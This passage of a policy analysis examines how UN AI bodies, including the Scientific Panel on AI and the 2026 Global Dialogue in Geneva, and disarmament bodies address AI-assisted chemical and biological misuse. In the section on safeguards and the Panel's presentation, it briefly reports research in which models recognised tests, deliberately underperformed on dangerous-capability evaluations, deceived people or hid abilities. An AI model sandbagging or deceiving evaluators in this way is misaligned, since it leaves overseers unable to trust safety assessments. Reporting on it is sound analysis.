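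The cyber box nevertheless weakens any claim that the mandate forced the members to be brief. In it they explained that the ability to find a flaw serves attackers as well as defenders, and the same is true of a model's ability to analyse how a virus infects cells. Armed forces also use cyber operations. Yet the members explicitly excluded only chemical and biological misuse, not cyber misuse, so far as it concerns the military domain.

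### Five cases under the exclusion

The members left "military domain" undefined, as governments had done in the resolution. They also used different criteria in their two statements on chemical and biological misuse. The list of evidence gaps classifies misuse by user, including non-State actors, while the exclusion classifies it by domain. The table applies both criteria to five invented cases.

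| Case | Is the user a non-State actor? | Does it concern the military domain? | May the Panel study it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A man asks a chatbot how to extract a plant toxin and poisons a colleague | Yes | No | Yes |
| A militia in a civil war uses a downloaded model to make toxic gas | Yes | Arguably | Unclear |
| A defence ministry uses AI to develop a nerve agent | No | Yes | No |
| A military laboratory uses AI to look for a treatment for plague | No | Yes | Probably not |
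| A university releases a model that designs proteins, and anyone can download it | There is no particular user yet | Not in itself | Probably, but only in part |

The members listed people like the poisoner among the gaps and plainly excluded projects like the defence ministry's.

Some state uses of AI are harder to classify. A civilian intelligence service might, for example, use AI to choose a poison for one dissident living abroad. This case is not on the list of gaps because the service is part of a state, and the exclusion may not cover it because it has nothing to do with a battlefield. The members could study it without breaking their own rule, but they have not committed to doing so.

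The militia passes one test because the members made no exception for non-State actors that fight wars, but it may fail the other because it wants the gas for combat. If the same fighters released the gas in a market, most people would call it terrorism and the Panel could study it. The chemistry and the model's advice would be identical in both attacks, so it makes little sense for scientists to examine only one.

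The plague laboratory's work is lawful, so the members' sentence on *malicious* use does not apply to it, but their general exclusion of military AI probably does. Awkwardly, they might then have to leave out a military laboratory's published research on detecting misuse, even where it would help them judge a civilian model.

The protein model shows the most basic problem with the rule. It is an open-weight model, meaning its developer has published the trained parameters and anyone can run it on their own computer. Nobody has misused it yet, but a chemist, a terrorist or an army could download it tomorrow. The members could assess whether it can design a toxin, but they could not limit that assessment to "the extent" that civilians might use it, because the model has the same capabilities for every user.

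The simplest solution is for the Panel to study any model that a company or university releases to the public, regardless of who might later use it. The two military projects would still be excluded if they relied on their own systems. The members' text is consistent with this reading, though the members did not adopt it.

### The evidence available at the time

Two works from February 2026 had already addressed the question that the Panel's members left open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, has a chapter on biological and chemical weapons. It found that AI systems can provide expert-level laboratory instructions and details about pathogens. It also reported that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. It remained hard to judge how much practical obstacles,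 such as the difficulty of obtaining materials, still hold people back.

Hong and colleagues tested uplift directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Some participants could use AI models, while the others had only the internet. On the main measure, completion of the core steps, 5.2% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

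If the two groups were about equal in size, those percentages amount to four people against five. This is not evidence that AI helped novices finish the job, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though by margins that could be due to chance.

The trial's participants also used models from mid-2025, which were already ageing when the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote their report. The Panel cited research in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the systems available at the report's launch were about two or three doublings ahead of those in the trial. Progress in programming does not translate directly into laboratory skill, but it is a reason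 not to treat the trial's result as final.

The members' claim that studies show AI lowering the expertise threshold is too simple given this research. Tests of models' scientific knowledge support it. The best score on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. But the trial that tested what novices can do with a model's help does not support the claim, at least on the main measure. The members could have presented both kinds of evidence together, as they did with the employment figures from the United States and Denmark, and explained to governments why the results differ.

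The Preliminary Report states the right principle in its governance chapter, which says that evaluators must test the whole deployed system, including its tools, its environment and its users, "not the model alone". A trial with novices does this, but an exam for a chatbot tests only the model.

Their material on self-driving laboratories is also relevant. If novices fail mainly because they handle cells and liquids badly, machines that carry out the experiments might remove the obstacle that the trial seems to have found. This is speculative, because a would-be attacker would still need access to such a laboratory and its operators could refuse suspicious orders. But a scientific panel could track such developments from year to year.

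### Findings on safeguards

Much of the Preliminary Report's discussion of safeguards applies to chemical and biological misuse, although the report rarely makes the connection. It notes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, and cites the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all of which include chemical or biological risks. But each developer sets its own thresholds, and the report found no standard method of evaluation and no outside verification.

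This matters more for pathogens than for most other risks. Outsiders can check many claims about a chatbot by using it, but they cannot easily check a company's finding that its model gives no serious help with a virus, because the test questions are sensitive and few people are qualified to judge the answers. According to the members, even government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share.

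The tests may also give misleading results. The members cited research in which AI models recognised that they were being tested, and other research in which models deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous capabilities. A company might therefore underestimate a model's knowledge of toxins.

**Open-weight models.** The members compared four ways of releasing a model, from fully proprietary to fully open. They judged the developer's ability to limit misuse to be highest for proprietary models "but currently insufficient", and "almost none" for the three open kinds, since other people can retrain those models for malicious purposes. Their example of misuse was malicious software. A downloaded model that gives advice on toxins raises the same difficulty, except that a software update can't fix people's vulnerability to a toxin.

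The panel's members cited studies finding that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. They were discussing fraud and fairness, but the finding also means that a company could test a model's refusals of questions about poisons thoroughly in English and still leave them weak in, say, Tigrinya. Models also tend to be less accurate in those languages, which may make the dangerous answers less useful.

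The members' central idea also applies to this subject. They described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may receive it too late. According to the United Nations transcript of the June briefing, Bengio said that the stakes should guide such decisions, because some risks have very high stakes and others are more manageable. The stakes of a deliberately caused pandemic are about as high as any. The members could have presented it as the clearest case of their dilemma, but they listed it among the things that scientists do not yet know.

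### Why the passages are so short

The mandate explains why the report omits state weapons programmes, and it may have made members wary of anything to do with weapons. At the June briefing, Russia asked that the report deal only with non-military uses of AI, and India asked for strict adherence to the agreed mandate. Neither request can have caused the exclusion, since Bengio had already told the meeting that the report would include a part on the scope of the mandate, but both show that governments were paying attention to the report's scope. The mandate cannot explain why the members said so little about non-State actors, whom they had decided to include.

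The need for consensus probably reduced the space given to weapons of mass destruction. Specialists disagree about how much AI would help someone build such weapons, and Ressa said that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. However, the members also disagreed about the balance between risks and opportunities, and researchers are at least as divided over whether people could lose control of advanced AI, yet the members discussed loss of control in several chapters.

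The members had little time for any topic, and they said they had not tried to cover all risks. A full chapter on pathogens would have been difficult to write in six weeks, but a paragraph would have been feasible. The evidence was already in print, one of the co-chairs had led the work, and the report included 386 references on other matters.

The remaining explanation is the members' expertise and how they organised themselves. They chose working groups according to what they knew, and people with a month and a half to write will mostly write about their own fields. No group had biological or chemical risk as its subject. Bengio could have supplied the missing paragraph, but he was one of forty members and already had another report where he could make the case. Most likely, nobody on the Panel was responsible for the topic and the deadline left no time to find someone to take it on. This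 is an inference from how the members worked, and private negotiations could have mattered more than the published record suggests.

At the launch, Bengio said that companies were "worried about bio-risks". In the United Nations (2026) press release, he said science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". Both statements are stronger than anything in the report's four passages, which fits Ressa's description of the text as a floor.

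### The planned thematic briefs

The Panel can return to the subject in a thematic brief before its next annual report. The preliminary report names briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. It also mentions possible briefs on AI in space, quantum technology, legal and judicial systems, and financial markets. None of these is about chemical or biological risk.

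At the June briefing, the European Union proposed nine subjects for briefs, including the malicious use of AI by non-State actors. Ressa replied by listing the environment, child safety and the other subjects that later appeared in the report. The EU's proposal on malicious use was closer to the topic of weapons of mass destruction, but it did not mention biological or chemical weapons, so a brief on it could deal entirely with fraud and hacking.

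The members said that their list was open-ended and that they were ready to take on new tasks from governments. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* web page, briefs will cover emerging or fast-moving issues, and the next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. Bengio also told governments that the Panel might set up a way to consult outside experts. Biosecurity specialists could then supply the knowledge that the forty members seem to lack, without a change to the mandate.

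## The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva 2026

The Panel's co-chairs presented their report to governments on 6 July 2026, the first day of the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Secretary-General Guterres opened the two-day meeting by calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, a subject the Assembly had placed outside the Dialogue's mandate. No speaker in the opening ceremony or the Panel's presentation mentioned biological or chemical weapons, although the mandate leaves room to discuss how civilian AI might help people make them. The meeting's co-chairs did not mention them either in the four areas of agreement they identified afterwards.

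### Participants and format

Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired the meeting. ITU and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, coordinated the secretariat and worked with ODET. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives a higher figure of over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. That figure may include everyone who registered, since the technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said at the opening ceremony that more than 4,000 people had registered.

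UN bodies, companies, universities and accredited campaign groups could attend, but nobody could come in a purely personal capacity, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. UNODA could therefore attend, and a biosecurity researcher could do so on behalf of a university.

Countries had three minutes each to speak in the plenary, and heads of state and government had five. The microphone switched off automatically when the time ran out. A minister who warned that a chatbot might help someone make a toxin would have had little time left to explain what governments should do about it.

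The co-chairs, López and Tammsaar, wrote a summary that commits no one, and governments did not negotiate a declaration. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reports that López spoke in April of producing tangible outcomes. The organisers hoped that the thematic sessions would suggest "possible priority actions" for the summary. A country that wanted biological misuse on the record had to raise it and hope that the co-chairs would include it.

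### How the organisers arranged the themes

The co-chairs held six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). The ranking covers only broad themes, so a company that chose safety may have been thinking of pathogens, hacking or chatbots that harm children.

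The organisers grouped the Assembly's seven themes into four thematic sessions, listed on the meeting's website (United Nations, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). The table pairs these sessions with the four areas of agreement (UN Innovation Network, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). The pairing is approximate because the co-chairs drew their conclusions from the meeting as a whole.

| Thematic session | Assembly themes | Closest area of agreement |
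| --- | --- | --- |
| Opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications | AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity |
| Bridging AI divides | Capacity gaps; open-source software, open data and open models | Divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills require investment and cooperation |
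| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safe systems; compatibility between approaches to governance | Nobody can govern AI alone, and approaches should be interoperable |
| Human rights | Human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight | Human rights matter throughout the life of an AI system, especially the protection of children |

Open models were assigned to the session on divides, where the main question was how poorer countries could get access to AI. The Panel had just reported that developers of open models have almost no means of preventing misuse. A participant who wanted to discuss whether a downloadable model could help a chemist make a nerve agent would have had to raise it there, among people discussing computing power and training, or in the safety session, where open models were not part of the official theme.

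The safety session ran for nearly three hours on the second morning, at the same time as the human rights session, so a delegation with only one AI specialist had to choose between them.

### Guterres on civilian and military AI

Guterres named four priorities in his opening speech: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency. Under safety, he asked for "common baselines for frontier systems", meaning the most advanced models, and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. He developed the example of children's safety, although a test of whether a model gives dangerous biological advice would be an obvious part of such a baseline.

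Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge with three rules. Companies should not release a system accessible to children until it has undergone child-specific testing and independent oversight. They should not let their systems generate sexual images of children, and their systems should connect children in distress with human help. Many biosecurity specialists would want similar pre-release testing and outside oversight for models with advanced knowledge of pathogens, but Guterres did not suggest extending the first rule to them. Child safety was also prominent elsewhere that summer, including in talks among advanced economies hosted by France, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

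Near the end of the speech, Guterres turned to weapons. He said that the Dialogue was about civilian AI, "but AI does not respect that line", because the same models and chips had moved onto the battlefield. He was mainly concerned about autonomous weapons, which he called "killer robots", and he wanted international law to ban them.

Guterres's argument about models crossing the line applies at least as well to chemical and biological weapons, and a speaker could raise civilian misuse of a chatbot within the mandate. He instead chose the type of weapon that the mandate most clearly excludes.

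Nobody objected during the rest of the ceremony, the Panel's presentation or the first four national statements. This is only weak evidence that governments would tolerate a discussion of weapons, because ambassadors rarely correct a Secretary-General in public and most speakers had presumably brought prepared texts. A proposal for a standing agenda item on weapons might have met more resistance.

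Annalena Baerbock, the President of the General Assembly, made the only reference to weapons of mass destruction in the ceremony. She said that governments had deliberately slowed the development of nuclear energy because of the dangers of nuclear weapons, and contrasted this with the speed of AI. The Advisory Body had often used historical comparisons of this kind in 2024. She spoke only of the benefits of AI for biology, and imagined the World Health Organization using it to detect outbreaks before they became pandemics.

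### The Panel's findings and their reception

The Panel had an hour to present its report. Bengio said the consequences already visible included emotional attachment to chatbots, new weaknesses in cybersecurity and unequal access to AI. He also described tests in which models deceived people or hid their abilities. Five days earlier, at the report's launch, he had mentioned companies' worries about biological risk, but he did not repeat the point to governments. Ressa gave three examples of harm: a medical mistranslation, old software flaws that an AI model had found, and a 14-year-old boy who died after months of conversation with a chatbot.

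Seven members then spoke, one for each working group. The security group's speaker covered cyberattacks, control of AI systems, synthetic media, energy, water and electronic waste. None of the seven mentioned that the Panel had listed chemical and biological misuse among the questions it could not yet answer. The subject took up four short passages in the report and was easy to leave out with seven fields to cover in the hour. But governments that relied on the presentation would not have learned that the Panel had considered it.

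The Panel's executive summary named biotechnology among the fields in which AI may allow novices to do harm, but UN News' *'The science is here'*, an article on the launch, gives only fraud and disinformation as examples of misuse. Tammsaar also described misuse in political terms before the meeting. He said in an interview in allAfrica's *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'* that AI in the wrong hands could serve coercion and propaganda, erode trust in governments and undermine democracy.

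The leaders of Estonia, El Salvador, Georgia and Libya gave the first national statements. Estonia's president asked for AI systems that can withstand misuse and cyberattacks. Georgia's president warned that misuse could distort people's perception of reality badly enough to cause global instability. He also spoke of preventing existential risks but did not name any. El Salvador's vice-president described his country's AI law and new AI agency, and Libya's leader focused on Africa's small share of the world's data centres. None of the four mentioned biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or proposed a subject for the Panel to study. Luxembourg's prime minister, who spoke next, thanked the Panel for a useful report.

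Four statements are a very small sample of 163 delegations, and two of the four countries had supplied the Dialogue's co-chairs. Later speakers may have raised pathogens or poisons. The early speeches show only that the UN's leaders, the Panel and the first governments did not mention the subject when they introduced the meeting.

### The session on safety

The session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI was the best fit for discussing severe misuse. But it also covered interoperability, which here means making different countries' rules work together, and that topic dominated the opening. A facilitator from the World Intellectual Property Organization compared AI rules to electrical plugs, which differ from country to country but work with an adapter.

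The co-chair from Costa Rica argued that the countries with the most computing power also influence which risks researchers measure and which tests they accept, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. She said institutions in the United States had produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. She proposed that countries agree before the 2027 Dialogue on shared terms, comparable classifications of risk, compatible incident reports and ways of testing models in several languages.

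This would be a practical way to cover chemical and biological misuse without a debate about weapons. Anyone who draws up a common classification has to decide whether to include such misuse and how severe to rate it. Multilingual testing would also address the Panel's finding that models are less safe in languages with little training data.

Her fellow co-chair, Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, came closest to raising weapons of mass destruction. She called for precautionary action, based on independent expert advice, on "the most severe risks" and for the most vulnerable groups. She named children as a vulnerable group but gave no example of a severe risk. She also wanted the Panel's work to connect with the international network of AI safety and security institutes, whose members could give the Panel access to people who test models.

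Gill recommended regularly updated lists of risks, controlled testing and staged release, so that developers find problems before a system spreads widely. He also suggested linking national "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, so that countries can share evidence. Staged release suits biological risk, particularly for open models, which a developer cannot recall once released. Sharing evidence is harder because the test questions are sensitive. Governments would have to restrict who sees them, which might leave out many of the countries the Dialogue was meant to include.

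Syed Ahmed of the technology company Infosys said his firm had trouble using AI to match different sets of rules because the same term can have different meanings. In one international standard, he said, "transparency" means that a model's decisions can be explained, while in the EU's AI Act it means keeping logs and other evidence. Tests for biological risk could cause the same confusion. One country might accept a written exam for the model while another required a laboratory trial with novices, and both would report that they had tested for biological misuse.

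These speakers did not mention weapons, but the session continued for more than two hours after their remarks, and other panellists or delegates may have mentioned them.

### Disarmament officials and civil society

The speakers at the opening ceremony were the two co-chairs, Guterres, Baerbock, the heads of ITU and UNESCO, and Gill. Gill is a former disarmament ambassador, but he spoke as technology envoy and did not bring up the weapons treaties. UNODA, the OPCW and the BWC's Geneva-based support unit had no speakers in the ceremony. The safety session opened with people from the UN's intellectual property organisation and its computing centre, Costa Rica, the Partnership on AI and Gill's office. Its first panel had members from Infosys, the Scientific Panel, the governments of Japan and the United Arab Emirates, and the EU's data protection authority.

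Disarmament officials could still have attended as part of the UN's delegation, spoken later or taken part in side events, which were on the programme but outside the plenary. The AI for Good summit also took place that week. A side event on biological risk would show that someone in Geneva was interested in the subject, but it would not have required governments to respond.

After the meeting, campaign groups used the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* to ask for closer coordination with bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, so that AI-specific mechanisms would not work in isolation. They also asked the Dialogue to reaffirm the role of the UN's human rights office. The request for coordination is a good argument for involving the BWC and the OPCW too, because both already have specialists who follow developments in their fields.

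### The co-chairs' conclusions

The four areas of agreement do not contain the words "safety" or "security", even though one of the four sessions was about safe and secure AI and most groups outside government had ranked safety first. Interoperability, the other half of that session's topic, appears in the fourth area. Capacity, which governments had ranked first, appears in two areas. Children were the only group the co-chairs singled out for protection.

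López and Tammsaar listed the points on which participants agreed, not everything they discussed. If ten countries had asked for work on biological weapons and two had objected, the list could have omitted the subject. Still, the areas of agreement contain no request for the Panel to examine chemical and biological misuse, and nothing a government could cite to support one.

### Preparing for New York

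The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page for the 2027 meeting. The announcement gives no themes, which leaves open whether the agenda will include severe misuse.

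Cha's country, South Korea, hosted the summit that produced the Seoul Blueprint, which includes a clause on WMD proliferation. It then co-sponsored the resolution on military AI that lacked the clause. Its record therefore does not show how hard Cha might press the topic.

Two practical arrangements may shift the meeting's focus towards development. It will take place back-to-back with the UN's annual forum on science, technology and innovation for the Sustainable Development Goals, and many delegates may attend both. ODET, which focuses on digital divides, will take over coordination from ITU and UNESCO.

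The 2026 co-chairs began their consultations in January. If Williams and Cha also start in January, they will have about four months to choose topics. They must also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. A government that wants the Dialogue to discuss AI-assisted weapon-making could propose it in those consultations. The EU has already suggested a Panel brief on malicious use by non-State actors. If the Panel finished such a brief by the spring and it covered pathogens and toxins, the co-chairs could put it on the agenda as a scientific finding about civilian AI.

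## Links to the Office for Disarmament Affairs and the weapons treaties

A Panel brief on malicious use would need experts on pathogens and poisons, and the UN already employs some. UNODA's staff write a regular survey of science and weapons that covers AI in biology and chemistry, and officials who work on the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions follow the same developments for their treaties. None of them has a formal link with the Panel or the Dialogue, or had one with the Advisory Body. The best-documented contact came when the UN's disarmament advisers invited the technology envoy to speak to them.

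### Testing for links

Governments could link a disarmament body to an AI body by naming it in the AI body's mandate, or officials could link the two through a shared secretariat. A formal way for the disarmament body to submit evidence would also be a link, though it matters little if never used. The table shows which of these links exist for UNODA, the BWC (through its support unit), the OPCW and the 1540 Committee. "None known" means the published record contains no evidence from that body, although officials may have talked in private.

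| AI body | Test | UNODA | BWC | OPCW | 1540 Committee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advisory Body | Named in the mandate? | No | No | No | No |
| Advisory Body | Shared secretariat? | No | No | No | No |
| Advisory Body | Formal way to submit evidence? | General consultation only | General consultation only | General consultation only | General consultation only |
| Advisory Body | Evidence submitted? | Answered a UN survey that the members cited | None known | None known | None known |
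| Panel | Named in the mandate? | No | No | No | No |
| Panel | Shared secretariat? | No | No | No | No |
| Panel | Formal way to submit evidence? | No, informal consultation only | No, informal consultation only | No, informal consultation only | No, informal consultation only |
| Panel | Evidence submitted? | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| Dialogue | Named in the mandate? | No | No | No | No |
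| Dialogue | Shared secretariat? | No | No | No | No |
| Dialogue | Formal way to submit evidence? | General consultation only | General consultation only | General consultation only | General consultation only |
| Dialogue | Evidence submitted? | None known | None known | None known | None known |

The only link found is a weak one, a survey reply from the Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The Advisory Body mentioned the reply in a background footnote and did not use it as evidence about weapons.

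The Panel's members can consult outside experts, but they choose whom to ask. This is a weakness because the Panel seems to have no weapons specialist, so its members may not know what to ask or who could answer. A chemist at the OPCW who thought the Preliminary Report had neglected chemistry could write to the co-chairs, but they would have no duty to reply.

The BWC's support unit and the 1540 Committee would find it hard to use a formal route to the Panel even if they had one. The unit works for the treaty's parties, so it could describe their discussions but could not give an opinion on their behalf. The committee consists of the Security Council's member governments, which would first have to agree on a text. UNODA's staff and the OPCW's scientists are better placed to contribute.

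### Who staffs the Panel and who covers AI

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not list UNODA among the offices that helped it. The last page of its report names 21 people in the Panel's secretariat. The technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, is the coordinator, and eight of his staff at ODET handle support, fundraising, logistics and communications. Three people from United Nations University help with editing and drafting, and the other nine are the rapporteurs. The other UN Secretariat departments listed provided conference services, publicity and maps.

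Gill's years as a disarmament ambassador give the secretariat some knowledge of the weapons treaties. But this link is personal and would disappear if he changed jobs.

ODET and UNODA divide work on AI roughly into civilian and military uses. ODET supports the Panel, follows up on the Compact and will coordinate the 2027 Dialogue. UNODA deals with AI where it affects weapons and houses the BWC's support unit. A commercial chatbot that helps a novice grow a pathogen concerns both offices, because a civilian product is helping to make a banned weapon. Officials in either office could reasonably assume that the other was handling it.

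The UN also coordinates its work on AI through an inter-agency working group led by ITU and UNESCO. Officials could use the group to pass UNODA's findings to ODET, but a seat in it does not give an office the right to submit evidence to the Panel.

### The UN's disarmament advisers

The Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters advises the Secretary-General and oversees UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. For 2024 and 2025, Guterres asked the Board to consider how science and technology might affect peace and security by 2045. According to the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2025), its members spoke with Gill, the UN's lead official on AI, and heard briefings from the head of the BWC's support unit and a policy officer from the OPCW.

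The Board welcomed the Pact and the Compact, and noted that the Compact provided for the Panel and the Dialogue. Its members drew particular attention to military AI, which they thought the UN had neglected. They listed AI and the life sciences as one of four "critical convergences", alongside autonomous weapons, outer space and nuclear weapons, and warned that terrorists might use synthetic pathogens. But they directed their proposals for further talks to disarmament forums. They wanted the First Committee to discuss military AI and the UN Disarmament Commission to draw up principles on science and technology.

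One of their recommendations bears directly on misuse by private individuals. They asked states to pass national measures against the malicious use of new technologies, and suggested that governments consider the general purpose criterion when they do so. Under such a law, the legality of an AI system would depend on its intended purpose, as the legality of a flask of anthrax does under the BWC. The law would cover someone who trained a model to design a nerve agent. It would do little about a company that sells a general chatbot, because the company has no hostile purpose even if one of its customers does. A government would need a different rule for that case, such as a duty to test the model before release.

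The advisers also discussed a permanent UN body to monitor science and technology that affects peace and security, but decided the idea needed more discussion before they could recommend it.

The Board's programme for 2026 and 2027 is about confidence-building measures, such as exchanges of information, which states use to reduce mistrust. At its sessions in January and June 2026, it heard from a UNIDIR researcher about such measures for AI and from a UNODA official about the BWC's annual declarations, according to the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026). An obvious next step would be to combine the two subjects, for example by having states describe in their BWC declarations how they test AI models for biological risk. However, the members' stated priorities are mainly avoiding nuclear escalation and protecting civilians in war. They will draft detailed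 recommendations in January 2027 and complete them in June, a month after the second Dialogue.

UNIDIR has launched a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security and a Science and Technology Watchtower. Both could supply the Panel with research, and because UNIDIR is independent, its researchers can publish without waiting for governments to agree. But the institute is short of secure funding, and the money it receives from the UN's regular budget may be cut. Under UN80, the UN's current reform programme, officials plan to align its work more closely with UNODA's while keeping its research independent.

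### The Secretary-General's science and technology report

The closest link between AI policy and the weapons treaties is the Secretary-General's report on new science and technology that could affect weapons and disarmament. Few people outside the First Committee read it. The subject has been on the committee's agenda since 1988, according to UNODA. An early report reached the General Assembly in October 1990, and governments agreed that the world should be better prepared to follow technological change. The Assembly passed no resolution on the subject between 2006 and 2017, when it requested the current series of reports.

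India continues to make the request. With 17 other countries, it tabled the 2024 draft, *Role of science and technology in the context of international security* (United Nations, 2024), and it tabled the resolution again a year later. India told the First Committee that the pace of technological change calls for a "system-wide assessment" (India, 2025).

The report gained higher-level support when leaders asked the Secretary-General, in Action 27 of the Pact, to continue it. UNODA is responsible for carrying out that request, according to the United Nations' *Action 27(e)*, a web page that tracks progress. UNODA finished the 2025 edition on time and was due to issue the next one by 31 August 2026. The undated page lists that edition as not started.

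The 2025 edition has a chapter on biology and chemistry, as does the United Nations' *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2024). In the United Nations' *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2025), UNODA's staff distinguish between two kinds of AI that the Panel's members did not separate:

- **Biological design tools**, such as models that design proteins, might let someone develop an agent that gets past existing safeguards, in particular export controls. Those controls work from lists of known agents and equipment, so a newly designed toxin might not be on them.
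- **Large language models**, the kind behind chatbots, might help someone find materials and information for a biological weapon. They could also reduce the training and skill that such a project requires.

The distinction matters for policy because a language model mainly helps people who lack expertise, while a design tool is more useful to people who already have it. A developer can train a language model to refuse dangerous questions, but a design tool produces a sequence or a structure rather than a written answer, so a refusal to chat about weapons would not be much of a safeguard.

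UNODA's staff also note that researchers can now run experiments remotely in cloud laboratories. The Panel's members praised a related technology, the self-driving laboratory, without considering misuse.

UNODA's report fills a gap that the Panel left on chemistry. Language models are increasingly able to plan a synthesis, design the experiment and analyse the result. They can also do retrosynthesis, working backwards from a target molecule to obtainable ingredients. Drug companies use this to find cheaper ways to make medicines, but a poisoner could use it to find a route that avoids government-controlled chemicals. UNODA's staff also think the same methods could support the CWC by strengthening chemical forensics, the work of tracing where a sample came from.

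The chapter is only about two pages long, in a report that also covers drones, lasers, hypersonic missiles and 3D-printed guns. UNODA mentions that AI companies have begun to assess these risks but does not report what they found. It cites only two studies to support this, both from January 2024, and one of them is by RAND, a research organisation that does not sell AI models. Companies had released several newer generations of models by the time UNODA published the chapter in July 2025.

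The chapter also makes no connection to the UN's civilian AI process. UNODA's staff list the resolution on military AI and the talks on autonomous weapons as the relevant intergovernmental work on AI, and the two treaties as the relevant work on biology and chemistry. Neither list includes the Compact, which governments had adopted ten months earlier and which already provided for a scientific panel. The Panel did not exist yet, so the edition due in 2026 was the first that could mention it.

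UNODA's report weakens the argument that commercial chatbots fall outside the remit of disarmament officials. The Assembly asked for a survey of science that affects security and disarmament, and UNODA's staff included language models as a routine part of it. The Panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research, so its members could cite the survey as part of that research. Nobody could accuse them of entering the military domain by citing a UN document about civilian products.

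### The military AI track

The Assembly has a separate process for military AI, which the Panel leaves out. The Secretary-General received 49 submissions for his June 2025 report on the subject, 31 of them from states, according to Bruun and colleagues. A similar request about autonomous weapons a year earlier drew submissions from 73 states. Most governments apparently had little to say yet about other military uses of AI.

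The submissions were mostly about the battlefield. States worried about less time for targeting decisions, loss of human control over force, and accidental escalation. They listed "malicious use" among the challenges, but none of the eleven priorities they identified for future talks concerns chemical or biological weapons. The closest is a call for national rules to make private companies comply with international law. Guterres addressed one danger from weapons of mass destruction in his conclusions, urging nuclear-armed states to agree that only humans will decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

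In December 2025 governments adopted resolution 80/58 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Russia, North Korea, Burundi, Israel and the United States voted against it, though the last two had not opposed the first resolution in 2024. The new resolution called for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, open to all states and to companies, researchers and campaign groups. Governments were to discuss the conclusions of the Secretary-General's report, which was mainly about the use of force.

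A government could still have raised chemical or biological weapons there. A defence ministry that uses AI to design a nerve agent is acting in the military domain, so the case falls within the process and outside the Panel's remit. The process does not cover the same misuse by civilians, because the 2024 resolution excludes civilian AI. Bruun and colleagues describe the separation between military and civilian AI at the UN as clear, which is true of the mandates, but the technology is less clearly separated.

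The division is less harmful for state programmes than for private misuse. A defence ministry that makes a nerve agent violates the CWC, and OPCW inspectors can investigate. The military AI talks would add a discussion of the software but would not be the main defence. The division is more harmful when the case involves a militia in a civil war. The Panel's members might consider the militia military, while governments in the military talks might consider the commercial AI model it uses civilian, and both could decline the case in good faith.

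### Science review under the two conventions

The BWC and the CWC each have a review conference every five years, at which governments assess new science. At the pace the Panel cites for software tasks, the length of task that leading AI systems can complete would double roughly 9 to 15 times between conferences. Their skill in biology may not improve as fast, but delegates would still be relying on an outdated assessment for most of the five years.

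The working group on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has been trying to set up a scientific advisory mechanism to close this gap. According to the United Nations, the mechanism would help governments understand the risks and opportunities of advances in biology and advise them accordingly. In July 2025 the group was still negotiating it. Because the group works by consensus, a single government can hold up the mechanism even if nobody objects to scientific advice itself. For instance, a government that opposes new verification measures might refuse to let the mechanism go ahead without a deal on the rest. The next fixed occasion for a decision is the Review Conference, which must take place by 2027.

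Until the parties create the mechanism, the Panel has no scientific counterpart at the BWC. Panel members could talk to the support unit, but its few staff mainly do administrative work.

The Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters nevertheless called the working group's discussions of science a promising model for other treaties. A mechanism would also let the Panel divide the work with biologists working for the treaty's parties. The Panel's members could assess what an AI model can do, such as how reliably it corrects a laboratory protocol. The biologists could then judge how much that help would matter to someone trying to make a weapon.

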